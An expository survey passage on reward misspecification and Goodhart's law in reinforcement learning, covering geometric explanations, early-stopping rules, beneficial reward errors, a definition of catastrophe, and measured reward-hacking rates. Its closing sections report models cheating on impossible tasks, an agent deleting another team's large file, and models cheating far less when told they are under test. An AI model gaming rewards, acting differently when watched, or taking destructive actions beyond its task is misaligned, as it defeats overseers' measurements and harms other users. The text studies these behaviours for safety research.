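Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of occupancy measures to explain why this happens in MDPs. They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which moves the occupancy measure in whichever feasible direction raises the proxy return fastest.

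Inside the polytope, this direction is parallel to the projected proxy reward. If the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path meets the boundary, it turns and follows the boundary in the direction that still raises the proxy. The true return may fall along this direction.

In the running example, suppose the proxy reward is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the agent starts by picking each route equally often.

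| Point on the path | Share of A, B, C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.33 | 6 |
| Meets the boundary | 47%, 53%, 0% | 9.53 | 8.95 |
| End | 0%, 100%, 0% | 10 | 8 |

Until it reaches the boundary, the agent is mainly learning to avoid route C, which raises both the true and the proxy return. After that, it can only shift between A and B, and any shift that raises one return lowers the other. The true return can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that boundary. Here the first angle is 16.1 degrees and the second is 5.2 degrees, so the condition is met.

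In larger environments the path may meet many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path turns further and further away from the proxy's direction. This explains why a fall in true return becomes more likely late in training.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward. It uses four kinds of small generated environment (grids, grids with a cliff, random transitions and trees), with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each environment, it draws two random reward functions and forms proxies by moving from one to the other in steps. It then computes policies under increasing optimisation pressure, either by reducing an entropy bonus or by making choices follow the optimal action values, Q*, more strictly. After scaling returns to lie between 0 and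 1, it measures the drop from the highest true return to the true return at the greatest pressure.

This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of them. In further tests on random environments, larger drops were correlated with larger angles between the proxy and true reward (0.29) and, very weakly, with longer horizons (0.07). The number of states made no clear difference. The number of actions explains almost none of the variation (correlation −0.06), although the paper calls its effect surprisingly significant.

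The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers chose the rewards and environments, so it is not an estimate of how often reward hacking occurs in practice. Deliberately built proxies can lead to reward hacking more often. Skalse and colleagues cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies did so in five of nine settings. With language models, too, the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the fall was less steep with larger reward models and more training data.

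### When to stop optimising

If a designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the geometry gives a rule for stopping before the true return can fall. Let π_i be the current policy and π_{i+1} the next one on the path. Write M R̂ for the proxy reward projected onto the directions parallel to the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first i for which

[J_R̂(π_{i+1}) − J_R̂(π_i)] / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ × ‖M R̂‖

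The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. Dividing it by ‖M R̂‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the path and the projected proxy. The rule therefore allows optimisation to continue only while this angle is at most 90° − θ. Since the true reward is within θ of the proxy, the path is at most 90° from the true reward, and the true return cannot fall.

In the example, the cosine is 1 on the way to the boundary and 0.09 along it. For θ = 16.1°, the agent stops when the cosine falls below sin θ = 0.28, so it stops at the boundary and keeps its true return of 8.95. The paper's printed pseudocode reverses this inequality, which would stop the agent at the start, where the cosine is 1.

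If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, as with steepest ascent, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true return over all rewards of a fixed size within θ of the proxy. If the training method lacks this property, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents the true return from falling. Underestimating θ is more serious, because the true return may then fall as much as it would without early stopping.

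Stopping can sacrifice true return even when the bound is correct. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C were 8, 10 and 0 instead. This reward is only 5.7° from the proxy, but a designer who assumes θ = 16.1° still stops at the boundary. The agent then gets a true return of 9.05, while continuing to B would have given 10.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in the true reward, but it also reduced the true reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the type of environment. The table gives the loss compared with full optimisation of the proxy when an entropy bonus controlled the optimisation pressure. A negative loss means that stopping early increased the true reward.

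| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 44% | 44% | −14% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | −62% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% | −21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | −49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | −43% |

Among runs in which full optimisation caused a drop, the researchers' fitted line implies that early stopping loses as much true return as it preserves when the drop is about 21 per cent of the range of returns. For smaller drops, it usually lost more than it preserved. The rule therefore suits tasks in which a fall in true return would be far worse than a missed improvement. It also requires a value for θ, which can be estimated by evaluating the true reward on a sample. Karwowski and colleagues describe a method that obtains better information about the true reward only when the current bound would otherwise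 stop the optimisation.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Regret and reward distances compare the rewards themselves, but the effect of an error also depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this for policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with reinforcement learning. This method repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest.

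They analyse a model with one prompt and a finite set of possible answers. The policy gives each answer a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If answers share no features, the score of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) × [R̂(y) − average proxy reward]

where the average is over the current policy. An answer's score therefore rises only if its proxy reward is above average, and it changes slowly if the answer is rare. When answers share features, a change in one also affects similar ones.

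This formula leads to three kinds of error:

- **Harmful.** A bad answer gets a higher proxy reward than the best one, or a middling reward that attracts the policy and delays progress.
- **Benign.** An answer other than the best one gets the wrong proxy reward, but one that is below the initial average, or the answer is very unlikely at the start.
- **Beneficial.** A mediocre answer gets a proxy reward that is too low, so the policy does not settle on it.

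Suppose the routes in the running example are three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the initial policy picks them with probabilities of 1, 49 and 50 per cent. Under the true reward, B's score initially rises about 33 times as fast as A's, so most of the probability moves to B, after which further learning is slow. If the proxy wrongly gives B a reward of 0, only A's score rises. This proxy speeds up learning of the best answer, even though the projected angle between it and the true reward is 49 degrees.

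Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability p approaches zero. The relative saving may be modest, though, because their bounds on training time grow like p^(−14/13) without the error and 1/p with it, so the guaranteed ratio grows only like p^(−1/13). Reducing p a millionfold raises this ratio by a factor of about 3.

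Conversely, a reward with a STARC distance of zero from the true reward can slow learning. For example, dividing all rewards by 10 makes policy gradient take ten times as long at the same step size.

The effect of errors on rare answers depends on the amount of optimisation. In the earlier example, the overrated route C made up only 1 per cent of the data, yet an agent that optimised the proxy lost everything. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors have little effect up to a given training time, but their proof requires the answers' initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with that time. An overrated answer can therefore be harmless early in training and still be the one that the policy eventually prefers.

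They tested the theory by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a preferred answer above the alternatives. Their version does not count a mistake if every worse answer scores below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the standard measure, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting mistakes by the probability of the answers did not help consistently.

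Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each instruction sometimes led it to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only for following both led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. In some cases, giving half the reward for each worked better even though one instruction started out easier, so how easy each instruction is at the start does not alone determine which reward to use.

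### When a loss is a catastrophe

Normalised regret measures performance against the best and worst possible policies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that neither comparison identifies a catastrophe. An agent can fall far short of the best policy and still be useful. The worst policy is what a capable saboteur would choose, whereas the usual concern is an agent that causes damage while pursuing something else. Hackability does not identify a catastrophe either, because it does not measure how the agent's actual policy performs.

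They use two other reference values:

- The baseline value V₀ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected true return of a sequence of states that is unrelated to people's preferences. Formally, it is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

Performance V is catastrophic to degree c, between 0 and 1, if

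V ≤ V₀ − c(V₀ − V⊥)

At c = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of the present situation and its expected development.

Suppose V₀ is 7 and V⊥ is 1 in the running example. Route B has a regret of 2 but is better than having no agent. A policy with a return of 4 is catastrophic to degree 0.5, and route C exceeds degree 1. If V₀ were 9, route B would still have a regret of 2, but it would be harmful, though only to degree 0.125.

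Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one desirable and one undesirable location, each placed at random. Past human activity has brought the state near the desirable location, and people would continue to move it closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable state at deployment and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because a sequence of states that ignores people's preferences is as likely to be near the undesirable location as the desirable one.

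Their example from the computer game Minecraft shows why this level can be disastrous without being the worst possible. A random arrangement of blocks almost certainly contains none of the buildings a player has made, but also none of the structures the player would hate most.

The definition is hard to apply outside such examples because it requires a probability distribution over what people want and over how the world would develop without the agent. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, although common languages are expected to agree in practice. V is also an average over the designer's uncertainty, so the definition can miss a chance of ruin. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of earning 0 and a 90 per cent chance of earning 10 has an expected return of 9, which is above a baseline of 7.

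### A measured case in a frontier model

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks, including reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives results for tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Some involve coding, and others involve operating a computer through its screen. The table shows how often the models cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

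| Task and model | No such instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Impossible tasks make it easy to estimate the gap between the selected policy's proxy and true returns, which is the second bracket in the two-bracket split of regret. If each task counts as a single action, and the proxy gives 1 for an apparent success and 0 for an honest failure, the cheating rate equals the average gap per task, because no success can be genuine. For Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks without the instruction, this is 0.375.

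If the true reward ranks an honest failure above a disguised one, the comparison of prompts is also an example of hackability on these tasks, because removing the instruction raises the proxy return by 0.175 per task and lowers the true return. The size of that drop depends on how much worse a disguised failure is than an honest one, so regret cannot be calculated from the rates alone.

The tests can't be used to estimate the other main quantities. They are separate from the training environments, so their scores are not the reward the model was trained on. They don't show the largest error ε in that reward, its angle to the true reward, or how well the training data covered the model's later behaviour. Estimating the average error or the correlation would require careful human scoring of a sample of training episodes, and even that would not bound ε. Tracing a Goodhart curve would require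 proxy and true scores for versions of the model saved during training. Estimating the baseline and orthogonal values would require a model of what would happen if nobody deployed the system.

Cheating rates also vary greatly between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by the safety company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

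A model may also behave differently when it knows that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results, which it calls very tentative, from a November 2026 experiment using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When a line was added to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If the proxy overstates Fable 5.2's performance by 0.07 per task with the added line and by 0.34 without it, the lower figure is a poor estimate of the error in ordinary use.
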